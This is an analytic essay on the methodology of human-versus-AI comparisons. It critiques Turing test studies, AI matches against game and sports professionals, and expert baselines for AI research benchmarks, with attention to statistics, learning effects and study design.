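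In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), about 400 online participants each talked for five minutes with one witness, either a human or an AI, and then judged which it was. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 50% for the older GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and 67% for real humans. GPT-4 passed by the study's criterion because its 54% did not differ significantly from 50%. But it was significantly lower than the 67% for humans (*p* = 0.017), so judges could tell GPT-4 from people to some extent, despite the paper's title.

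Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, gives a way to convert one format into the other. It assumes that each witness leaves an impression of humanness, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that the judge says "human" when the impression is strong enough. Let *h* be the share of humans that judges take for human, and *m* the share of machines. A judge who has to choose between one human and one machine then picks the human with probability

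Φ((z(*h*) − z(*m*)) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. A more trusting judge has a higher z(*h*) and a higher z(*m*) by the same amount, so the judge's general readiness to say "human" cancels out. For GPT-4 the formula gives 59%, which means that judges would have picked GPT-4 over a human about 41% of the time. For ELIZA it predicts 20%, not far from the 23% that ELIZA later achieved in a real three-party test.

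How readily a judge says "human" should depend on how common machines are. Only one witness in four was human in the 2024 study, but judges said "human" about 48% of the time, assuming the groups were of equal size. Only about 35% of those verdicts were right, and judges' overall accuracy was about 60%. A judge who knew the mix could have scored 75% by calling every witness a machine. If all the judges had done this, GPT-4's pass rate would have been zero, even though they were no better at recognising it.

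Judges in another two-party study also behaved as if human and AI witnesses were equally common. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports on 616 games played by undergraduates, 395 of them with an AI witness. The judges said "human" in about half of the games, although only 36% of the witnesses were human. Their overall accuracy was 64%, the same as if they had always said "AI". In an earlier online game, by contrast, players leaned towards answering "AI". *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) suggests that they may have assumed few humans were online, or particularly disliked being deceived.

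Three-party tests avoid this problem, but the machine's score depends on the human witness it is compared with, so a bored or terse witness makes any machine look better.

### Eight rounds and six systems

The best-known three-party study is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from the online platform Prolific. Each person played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the judge and four as the human witness, in random order. Participants did not learn whether their verdicts were right.

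The study had six AI systems in four groups, and each judge met one system from each group. One group contained the two baselines, ELIZA and GPT-4o. Another contained GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with a plain prompt, which included only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. The other two groups had one system each, Llama and GPT-4.5, both with a "persona" prompt that added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

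Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Llama in 56% when those models used the persona. They picked ELIZA in 23%. The table shows the results by participant group, along with those of a later study with 15-minute rounds.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59% |
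| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | |

Judges who pick the machine as the human 73% of the time can tell the two witnesses apart but draw the wrong conclusion about which is human. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AI behave, and a model can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. This is a better explanation than that of Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), who argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine can at best match humans, so accuracy below 50% shows that researchers ran the experiment badly.

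This explanation also implies that the 73% result depends on withholding feedback from judges. Judges who learned the truth after every round might come to distrust slang and typing errors, much as feedback made people warier of bad advisers. If they reversed their verdicts on GPT-4.5, they would be right 73% of the time.

The study included ELIZA as a check on the judges. A system passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, which could also happen if judges weren't paying attention. Judges usually identified ELIZA correctly, so they must have been paying some attention. But about a quarter mistook ELIZA for a human, and Rahimov and colleagues think that this is a sign of a faulty test because the program is so simple. Jones and Bergen looked at those conversations and found that many judges had chosen ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI.

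But success against ELIZA shows only that the test can detect a very large difference. With few games, a system can pass while losing more than half of them. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below half. It would have failed if it had won the same share of 147 games, the number the persona version played there.

### What judges learn from a weak bot

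Repeated rounds produce far more data from the same number of participants. The 284 participants produced 1,023 games for analysis, whereas one game per pair would have produced 142, or about 24 per system. The drawback is opponent mixing, where a judge's experience with one system can affect their verdict on the next. For example, a judge who has just caught ELIZA may decide that machines ignore the question, and then pick GPT-4.5 as the human in the next round because it answers the question in casual slang.

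Randomizing the order of the systems spreads this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose judges pick GPT-4.5 as the human 65% of the time if they haven't yet met a baseline system, and 80% of the time if they have. GPT-4.5 follows the baseline in half of the sessions, so its average is 72.5%, close to the published figure. A study without weak opponents would report 65%. A weak bot could also make judges more suspicious, which would lower GPT-4.5's rate instead.

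The five-minute study is large enough for a rough comparison of games played before and after the judge met a baseline. GPT-4.5 with the persona played 254 games, so about 127 should fall in each group. A comparison of this size would detect a 15-point difference about three times in four. Jones and Bergen have published their data, so other researchers could make this comparison. The later games also come after more practice, which could still confound the result.

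The published evidence on whether practice makes judges more or less accurate is too weak to support either side. The number of games a judge had completed was significantly related to accuracy among Prolific participants but not among undergraduates. Rahimov and colleagues write that judges became worse at detecting AI over time, and treat this as a sign of a problem with the test. However, the 2025 preprint, the version they criticise, reports that accuracy rose as judges completed more games. If accuracy does rise with practice, the average over four judging rounds is slightly less favourable to the AI than a first encounter would be.

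Even that conclusion is doubtful. The analysis was exploratory and covered several characteristics in each sample, so one could easily be significant by chance. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* also found that people who had played more games were better at spotting AI, but players chose how many games to play, and those who were already good at it may have played more. In *Judging the Judges*, 50 people each read 50 transcripts of other people's games and gave verdicts without feedback, and they did not improve significantly.

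Rahimov and colleagues also object that participants read the instructions for both roles together and then switched between judge and witness, which may have confused them. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Its participants each played one game in one role, after a supervised warm-up, and the researchers still had to discard 8 of 84 games because someone had misunderstood their role. Confused judges would push every system's win rate towards 50%, which could make a poor imitation look better but couldn't produce GPT-4.5's 73%.

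Someone who has just been a witness knows which questions other judges ask, and may ask better ones when they judge the next round. Human witnesses, unlike the AI, may also try less hard by their fourth game.

### Longer conversations

Five minutes is short, particularly when the judge must split it between two witnesses. The median five-minute game had eight messages. In that study, judges were more accurate in longer games with Llama and less accurate in longer games with ELIZA. These correlations are weak evidence of the effect of time, because judges could end a game early. A judge who recognises ELIZA at once has no reason to continue, so the long ELIZA games are mostly those in which the judge was unsure.

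Jones and Bergen therefore ran a further study with 205 people from Prolific in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. Each person judged twice and was a witness twice. The study used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games.

The drop from 76% to 59% may not be due to the extra time alone, because the model also changed. Llama and ELIZA were in both studies, and their win rates on Prolific fell by 9 and 11 points. Either fall could be due to chance, though it is less likely that both were. More time may therefore help judges, lowering win rates by around 10 points. The study with more time also had fewer rounds, a different mix of opponents and probably judges with more experience of chatbots, and any of these could have contributed. Llama still won 56% of its games in that study, so a lack of time doesn't explain why it passed.

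Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Judges talked to both a student or staff member and GPT-4-Turbo, for 14 minutes on average, and identified the machine in 36 games. Each participant played only once, so neither practice nor earlier opponents could affect the result.

The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other studies found that models passed, but their own data give this idea little support. Only four of their 74 games (37 of which had no machine) lasted five minutes or less, and the judge was right in all four. Game length also did not significantly predict accuracy, although judges chose when to stop. The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. The prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, quite unlike the slangy persona. In Jones and Bergen's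 study, judges had only five minutes but still identified GPT-4o as a machine 79% of the time when it had a plain prompt.

The other 37 games measured a different passing mark. Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man pretends to be a woman. In the Canterbury version of that game, judges correctly told the man from the woman 43% of the time, so by Turing's standard a machine should be picked as the human in about 57% of games. But the interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 28% to 59%, which puts the passing mark between 41% and 72%. That range is too wide to tell whether GPT-5's 59% would pass. Narrowing it would take many participants, because each game needs three people.

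### A simple test and an enhanced one

Rahimov and colleagues tested whether the format changes the result by using the same model in two formats. In the simple format, people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk chatted with one partner for two minutes and said whether it was a human or an AI. In the enhanced format, the judge chatted with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes. They ran each format with and without a prompt that gave the AI a humanlike persona.

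| Format | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No persona | 28 | 13 | 68% |
| Enhanced | No persona | 27 | 2 | 93% |
| Simple | Persona | 18 | 23 | 44% |
| Enhanced | Persona | 22 | 9 | 71% |

Accuracy was 25 points higher in the enhanced format without the persona (95% interval 8 to 42) and 27 points higher with it (5 to 49). The paper reports chi-squared values of 4.97 without the persona and 6.21 with it, but its counts give 6.21 (*p* = 0.013) and 5.24 (*p* = 0.022). The paper seems to have reported 6.21 for the wrong comparison, and 4.97 matches neither. Both differences remain significant at the 5% level, so the errors don't affect the paper's conclusion that accuracy differed between the formats.

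The reason accuracy differed is much less clear. In the simple format, every partner was an AI, although participants thought they might be talking to a human. Accuracy in that format is therefore the share of participants who answered "AI", and someone who always gave that answer would have scored 100%. A result of 44% could mean that participants were very poor at recognising the model, or that they could recognise it fairly well but assumed most partners were human.

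If people in the simple format would have judged real humans to be human 67% of the time, as in Jones and Bergen's two-party test, the conversion formula implies that the same ability to tell humans from machines would produce an accuracy of 58% in a three-party test with the persona and 74% without it. The change of measure would then account for about 14 of the 27 points with the persona and about 6 of the 25 without it. This split is very rough because the 67% comes from other participants in a longer test.

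The rest of the improvement has too many possible causes:

- Time rose from two minutes to five. However, the judge had to share the five minutes between two chats, so the time per partner rose only from two minutes to about two and a half.
- Everyone earned $0.50, but in the enhanced format a correct verdict earned the judge another $0.50.
- The human witness earned the same bonus if the judge was right, so the two people were cooperating against the machine.
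- A short quiz removed inattentive people from the enhanced format only, a lopsided exclusion like the one in the first fraction experiment.

Rahimov and colleagues ran the four versions as separate experiments, so the people who signed up for each may also have differed.

The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the Llama in Jones and Bergen's study. Such a small model passed as human 56% of the time in the simple format, which suggests that the format was very easy to pass. But the 71% accuracy in the enhanced format isn't evidence that judges would catch a much stronger model as often. Jones and Bergen's three-party test lacked the bonus, the quiz and the cooperating witness, so it can't show how they would change GPT-4.5's 73%.

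### Testing one change at a time

To isolate each factor, a study would give everyone the quiz before assigning them to a format, so that the quiz screened out the same kind of people from every group. It would then randomise the number of partners, the minutes per partner and the bonus independently, creating eight groups. Every judge would contribute to all three comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, the study would need about 350 judges at each level of a factor, or 700 in total, if each judged once. Rahimov and colleagues compared 41 judges with 31. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether extra time helps only judges with a bonus, would take considerably more people.

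The two-party groups would need human witnesses in half of the games, and the researchers should tell judges this. Otherwise, differences in what judges assume about the share of machines would again look like differences in skill. To measure the effect of that assumption, researchers could vary the true share between groups and tell each group its share.

A three-party test also differs from a two-party test in two ways. The judge can compare answers side by side, and knows that exactly one witness is human. To separate their effects, a study could add a group of judges who talk to the two witnesses one after the other and then choose between them. These judges would also know that exactly one witness is human, but they couldn't put the same question to both at once and compare the replies. If they did as well as judges with two chats open, side-by-side comparison would not be what makes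 the three-party test harder for machines.

Studying the effect of weak opponents requires a different experiment. Researchers could randomly assign judges to play an opening game against ELIZA, an opening game against a strong model with a persona, or no opening game. All the judges would then judge the same new model, so any difference in its win rate between groups would come from the opening game. If half the judges who played an opening game were told whether their verdict was right, the study could also show whether feedback makes judges better at spotting machines or only more suspicious of whatever fooled them last time.

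## Poker, StarCraft and other matches against human experts

The result of a match depends partly on how much the format lets each side learn about the other. A player sees the score after every game and can change tactics before the next one, whereas a judge in a Turing test can finish a session without learning which verdicts were right.

Suppose a program wins 80% of its games against experts who are new to it, but after three games they discover a weakness and it wins only 30% of the rest. Its expected win rate would be 80% in a one-game match and 45% in a ten-game match. If the developer used a new program with a different weakness for every game, the expected rate would stay at 80% however long the match lasted.

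### AlphaStar's changing line-up

In December 2018, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) tested AlphaStar, its system for the strategy video game StarCraft II, against two professionals known as TLO and MaNa. AlphaStar won all ten games, but it was a group of programs, or agents, and the professionals faced a different one in each game. The agents had trained by playing each other and, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, preferred different strategies. One relied on large numbers of units called Disruptors, and others on Stalkers.

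This made it hard for MaNa to use what he learned in one game in the next. The format isn't necessarily unfair, since human professionals vary their strategies too. The ten wins are good evidence that the AlphaStar agents as a group could beat professionals who had little chance to study them, but weak evidence about how any one agent would have done in a long match.

In January 2019, MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live game. 9to5Google reported that he won after having more time to analyse the AI. The extra time may have helped, but his live opponent was another new agent, so he could have studied only AlphaStar's general style of play.

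The new agent also had the handicap of having to move a camera around the map as people do, while the earlier agents received a list of units and their properties directly from the game (DeepMind, 2019). It had also trained less, with the equivalent of about 20 years of play instead of 200, according to GamesBeat. Packt's *Google DeepMind's AI AlphaStar beats StarCraft II pros TLO and MaNa* reports that DeepMind rated the new agent almost as strong as the earlier version, but that rating came from an internal leaderboard, and DeepMind had not tested the new agent against a professional before the broadcast.

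Chance is another possible explanation, since even an agent that wins 80% of its games against MaNa would sometimes lose a single game. To find out whether the camera or MaNa's experience mattered more, DeepMind would have needed a series of games against two equally trained new agents, one with the camera and one without.

### Mirrored hands and overnight repairs

In poker, luck can hide a difference in skill for thousands of hands. In January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals who specialised in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players hold hidden cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, report that the match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands.

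The organisers reduced the effect of luck by dealing mirrored hands. When one professional held a pair of aces against Libratus's pair of nines, another professional, playing separately, held the nines against Libratus's aces, with the same shared cards on the table. Suppose the first professional wins $500 and the second loses $400. Either result alone would mostly reflect who had the aces, but together the professionals are $100 ahead, so they played the two sides of the deal slightly better than Libratus did.

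The arithmetic resembles that of a crossover. If *s* is the professionals' average advantage in skill and *c* is the value of holding the better cards, the two results are *s* + *c* and *s* − *c*. Their average is *s*, so the cards cancel out, as practice did for the paralegals. Some luck remains, such as whether a bluff meets a strong hand. The method also needs two people, because one person playing both sides would remember the hidden cards, as a radiologist might remember a scan. Libratus could play both sides because it did not carry its knowledge of the cards from one game to the other.

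Mirrored hands don't control for learning, and both sides learned during this match. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, the professionals studied together throughout and began to bet more aggressively early in each hand, probably to avoid the later stages, where Libratus was strongest.

Libratus updated its strategy overnight between days of play. It had calculated a strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes, and rounded other early bets to the nearest size in that set. After each day's play, it looked for sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the set. It typically calculated responses to three of these by the next morning, which would add up to 57 over 19 nights. It also randomly varied its own bets by up to 8% to make them harder to study.

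Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand), or about $1.77 million in chips overall. Libratus corrected weaknesses in its strategy every night, while its four opponents pooled what they learned. The comparison is reasonable because professionals also work on their weaknesses between sessions, but it doesn't show how a fixed copy of Libratus would have done against players who had studied it for 20 days.

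It would be hard to tell from the scores how much the repairs helped. The reported *p*-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand for the whole match, and about 80 for the difference between the first ten days and the last ten. Libratus's lead would have had to change by about 220, more than its entire winning margin, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. These estimates assume that the hands were independent, but Brown and Sandholm point out that both sides adapted.

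One pair of professionals could have played a fixed copy of the AI while the other pair played the self-repairing one. This would have separated the effect of the repairs from the effect of the humans' own learning, but the comparison would have been just as noisy, so it would have needed a much longer match.

### Five humans and one machine, or the reverse

Brown and Sandholm chose two-player poker partly because players at a larger table can collude, and because a bad player can make a mediocre one look good. Their next program, Pluribus, played at tables of six in 2019 in two formats and won in both. In one, five professionals played against one copy of Pluribus. In the other, one professional played against five copies, which did not cooperate with each other.

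When a program plays against five humans, the result shows whether it can make money against roughly the kind of opponents a professional usually faces. But its profit may come mainly from the weakest player, so winning doesn't prove that it is better than the strongest. Each human also has four other people to watch and sees relatively few of the program's decisions.

A human facing five copies of a program sees the same strategy in every other seat, which gives them more chances to find a weakness. Neither the human nor the copies can profit from weaker players, so this format tests one person against the program more directly, but it leaves out a large part of professional poker. Libratus mostly played a strategy designed to be hard to beat, not to exploit its opponents' mistakes. A professional who loses to five copies of such a program might still earn more than the program would at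 a table of amateurs.

Readers can compare the size of a win between the two formats only if they know whose winnings the report counts. If one copy of the AI wins 50 chips a hand from five professionals, each professional loses an average of 10, while if one professional loses 50 chips a hand to five copies, each copy wins an average of 10.

### Table tennis, game by game

Scores for each game in a match can show whether people improve against a machine. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports all the scores from 29 matches between people and a Google DeepMind robot. Each person played three games, even if one side had already won the first two. A coach graded the players' skill, and none of the players had faced the robot before.

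| Players | Robot's wins in game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 beginners | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 11 intermediate | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 advanced or better | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All 29 | 19 | 11 | 10 |

The robot won 13 of the 29 matches, or 45%. If each match had been a single game, it would have won 66%, including every match against an intermediate player. If only the third game had counted, it would have won 34%.

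The improvement after the first game is unlikely to be luck. Nine people lost the first game and won the second, and only one did the reverse. If the robot had been equally hard to beat in both games, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in fifty. The intermediate players won 38% of the points in the first game and 57% in the second.

It is less clear what the players had learned. Most had no particular strategy in the first game or were trying to find out what the robot could do. Some later discovered that it struggled with underspin, which makes the ball stay low. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments on the second and third games were more likely to have won their match, but they were also more skilled, which could explain both the discovery and the win.

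Other players may simply have got used to using a special paddle and facing a robot that several found loud and intimidating. All but one had practised with the paddle beforehand, but against the coach, not the robot.

Researchers could separate these explanations by secretly switching the robot to an equally strong control program with different weaknesses after the first game. Players would keep their improvement if it came from getting used to the noise and the paddle, but would lose much of it if it came from finding a weakness. DeepMind did something similar by changing its StarCraft agents, but it had no fixed agent for comparison.

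The robot was adapting too. It kept a score for each of its skills, such as a fast forehand to the left, and used a skill more often if it worked well against its current opponent. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that this learning explains the robot's recovery against intermediate players in the third game. The evidence for a recovery is very weak, because the robot's wins rose only from three in the second game to four in the third. Three of these players won the second game and lost the third, while two did the reverse. The robot's preferences among its forehand skills changed a great deal during matches, but that doesn't show that the changes helped.

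The rules also limited which of the robot's weaknesses people could exploit. The robot couldn't serve, so the human always served and neither side could win a point directly from the serve. In a smaller study with five other matches, humans could win points on half of the serves. The robot won one match and 5 of 15 games (33%), compared with 46% of games in the main study. Five people are too few for a reliable comparison, but the researchers also rated the robot's serve returns at about beginner level.

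### Professionals who meet the robot for the first time

Robots have since become much better at table tennis. Ace, a robot built by Sony AI, plays by standard competition rules and hits its own serves. In matches from April 2025, it won seven of 13 games against elite players but one of seven against professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes further matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace beat seven of them at least once, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. Ace won 17 of 24 best-of-three matches, according to the scores. Outside umpires attended only the later sessions, for matches against four of the eight players.

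These results mostly measure first encounters, since only one of the professionals returned to play Ace in a second session. Sony AI, by contrast, had trained Ace on shots from its earlier matches, including some against other professionals. Hirano said that human opponents' emotions help her anticipate what they will do, but that she couldn't read the robot this way. With more practice against it, she might have found other clues.

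The professionals' results show less sign of learning than those of DeepMind's opponents. Each session consisted of two to four matches. Ace won the first match in seven of the nine sessions and the last match in seven. Ryuzaki lost the first match 11–3, 11–2 and won the next two, which looks like adaptation, but Igarashi won the first match and lost the second.

Professionals may need only a few points to adjust to a new opponent, in which case most of the learning would happen within the first game. Ace could also aim left, right or to the middle with any of three kinds of spin, and it switched between these nine skills during a match to be less predictable. The scores come from only nine sessions, which is too few to rule out a moderate improvement by the humans.

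The returning player, Shiomi, won one of four matches against Ace on 26 February and neither of two on 18 March. Three weeks to think about the robot evidently did not help Shiomi enough to win, but Sony AI may have improved Ace in the meantime. To isolate human learning, Sony AI would have to keep the robot unchanged and invite the same professionals back several times.

Other robot sports are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Galbot played a singles tennis exhibition against the former champion Zheng Jie. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that the robot kept up rallies but fell over when a high ball forced it to move sideways. Zheng later began deliberately making it move around the court, so a longer match might have been much more one-sided.

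### Tiredness and the clock

Learning and fatigue affect win rates in opposite directions, so a steady win rate can hide both. In DeepMind's table tennis matches, people rested for at least two minutes between games and improved overall, so any effect of fatigue was smaller than the benefit of experience.

Fatigue is more plausible in the poker match. If the four professionals played equally often, each played 1,500 hands a day for 20 days. Mirrored hands don't correct for this, because both people in a pair get tired and the program doesn't. Libratus made its repairs only at night, so a fall in the professionals' winnings from morning to evening could be a sign of fatigue but not of a new repair. A fall from one week to the next could come from either. The organisers could also have given the players random rest days and compared their results before and after.

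In timed programming contests, people and machines solve the same problems separately, so neither side learns about the other. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak finished first, ahead of a system from OpenAI in second, in a ten-hour contest on a single optimisation problem. Two months later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, a five-hour contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11.

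Hourly scores from such a contest would not be enough to measure fatigue, because people make the easy improvements first and their progress usually slows anyway. Researchers could instead have rested programmers take over some of the solutions halfway through, after five hours, and compare their progress with that of the people who carried on. The rested programmers would need time to understand someone else's code, so the comparison would be fairer if the original programmers also switched to another person's solution at that point.

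### Guessing numbers against people and language models

Withholding results in a laboratory experiment can stop players from learning about their opponents, but they may still learn about the game. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a number-guessing game against other students and against two language models. Three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two thirds of the average won £3.

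Someone who expects the others to choose at random and average 50 might choose about 33. Someone who expects the others to reason this way might choose 22, and repeating the reasoning eventually leads to zero. A low number therefore suggests that a player has thought further ahead or expects the others to have done so.

The students chose an average of 29 against other students and 23 against the models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Three students (4%) chose zero against other students, and 11 (15%) chose it against the models. Six of the 11 said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize.

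Everyone first played six versions of the game against other students, then predicted other students' choices, and then played against the models. They saw no results until the end, but they could still work out the game by thinking about it, which would also have lowered their later choices. The six-point difference therefore includes the period effect from the crossover formula.

The timing of the games suggests that practice mattered. In three of the four sessions, the students played the relevant game against humans fourth or fifth out of six, after some practice. The difference in those sessions was 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.153). In the remaining session they played it first, and the difference, calculated from the averages, was about 12 points. That session had 18 people and could be unusual, but practice would produce the same pattern. Even the 4.1 points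 may include some learning from the prediction task and the last games against humans.

The wording of the instructions for the second game may also have contributed. They called the models "advanced", which could have encouraged students to expect sophisticated play whatever they thought of ChatGPT and Claude.

No students played the models first, so the experiment can't show whether playing one kind of opponent changed how they played the other. Someone who has just tried to outguess a supposedly very rational machine might choose a lower number against humans too. If half the students had started with the models, Barak and Costa-Gomes could have compared the two groups' first choices, which carryover couldn't have affected. But with 36 students in each group, they would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real six-point difference. They would have needed about 130 in each group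 to raise that chance to 80%.

Telling students the results after each game would have let them learn about the models, but might not have changed their choices much. Both models chose 50, so the students who expected them to choose zero were wrong, but those students still won the £3 because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50.

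## Expert baselines for AI research benchmarks

Most AI research benchmarks test people and models separately, unlike a match, where they compete at the same time. A few experts do the tasks once, and researchers compare every later model with the experts' score, called the human baseline. An error in the baseline skews every comparison in the same direction, and testing more models doesn't reduce that error.

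### What goes into a baseline

Researchers making a human baseline must decide who takes part, how long participants get, which tools they may use, how many attempts they get and what they are paid for. The biosecurity benchmark *ABC-Bench* (2026) used typical rules. Participants had up to five hours per task, did the tasks in a requested order and waited for approval at each milestone. They could use the internet, but could use AI only if a task allowed it. The researchers paid them for each completed task, however long it took.

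Time limits, task sequence and pay can each change the score. A five-hour cap lowers it for anyone who needed six hours. Doing tasks in sequence gives people practice for the later ones. Flat pay encourages people to finish, but not necessarily to do their best work.

Baselines also depend on how familiar people are with the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. It warns that the people it timed knew much less about the work than ordinary employees do, which may have made the tasks look longer. If a newcomer needs two hours for a task that an employee could do in one, a model that completes it is recorded as completing a two-hour task. The developers in METR's first productivity trial, by contrast, had worked on their projects for years.

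### TasteVal's 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data for language models. Participants describe each experiment to a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which runs it and reports back. They write no code themselves. For both people and models, an attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one processor or 120 hours of elapsed time.

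The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, with an average of three, and the best attempt became the baseline.

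The reading prepared the experts for the subject, but not for working with the coding agent. An automatic monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or included low-level coding details. It rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per attempt in the best human attempts, compared with 0.5 in the Opus 5.5 attempts. Across all human attempts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, which suggests the experts were still learning the format.

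Rejected experiments used no computing time, and no expert ran out of clock time. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore don't see the rejections as clear evidence that the format held the experts back. But an unfamiliar format can hide ability, which Ying and colleagues discuss as the difference between performance and competence. A practice task with the coding agent would have reduced the doubt about whether that happened here.

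Twenty models made six attempts at each task. The table shows five of the strongest, each at its highest effort setting. The compute multiplier is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution, and a score of 1 matches the best expert's result.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score | 95% interval |
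|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 | 1.01 to 1.31 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 | 0.91 to 1.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 | 0.94 to 1.32 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 | 0.91 to 1.35 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 | 0.80 to 1.37 |

Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline on both final score and computing time, and its advantage looks much larger in computing time. Scores improve slowly late in a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

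The 2.30 is partly indirect because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0, then converted the result into human units using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and humans. They also treated the human results as fixed when calculating intervals for the compute multiplier, so the intervals don't account for how much better or worse another group of experts might have done.

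### What taking the best attempt does

The best of several attempts tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if nobody improves. Let *X* and *Y* be two independent attempts from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The better one is

max(*X*, *Y*) = (*X* + *Y*)/2 + |*X* − *Y*|/2

The first term averages out to the mean. The difference *X* − *Y* has a standard deviation of √2σ, and its absolute value averages √(2/π) times that. The second term therefore averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ. The same calculation for more attempts gives:

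| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.42 |

Suppose experts average 50 points on a task, with a standard deviation of 10, and a model averages 55 over six runs. The model's average is 5 points above the expert average, but 3.5 below the expected best of three expert scores and 5.3 below the expected best of four. If the model's runs also have a standard deviation of 10, its best of six should be about 68, higher than all three expert figures. Researchers could therefore report the model as better or worse than experts from the same attempts, depending on whether they use the average or the best score for each side.

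TasteVal compares the best of about three experts with the average of six AI runs. This favours the humans, so the results probably understate Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert in the sample. The human baseline also rises with the number of experts, so it is harder to beat on a task that four people attempted than on one that two did.

These figures assume independent attempts. If one person tries twice and the two scores have a correlation of *r*, the expected gain from taking the better one is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.6 the gain is 0.36 standard deviations, plus any improvement from what the person learned on the first attempt.

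The best attempt is also a noisier measure than the average. With three experts, the best score has a standard error of 0.75σ, compared with 0.58σ for the average score, so one unusually strong recruit can make a model look worse.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeated attempts affect AI scores. The researchers ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 engineering tasks, with no human baseline. Taking the best of eight attempts raised the scores of the seven strongest models by 14 to 18 points out of 100. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.6 points less than GPT-6 Astra, but both scored about 58 on their best of eight.

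Those gains depend on choosing the best attempt after seeing the final grades, but an agent working on a real problem can see only its own test results. When Cole and colleagues instead chose the attempt that scored best on the cases available during development, about half of the gain remained.

### Best attempt or average?

The best expert attempt is the right baseline when someone could commission several attempts and keep the best. For example, a laboratory that gets three recipes for training a model will use whichever works best. The best attempt is also the right baseline for testing whether a machine can exceed what experts have shown to be possible.

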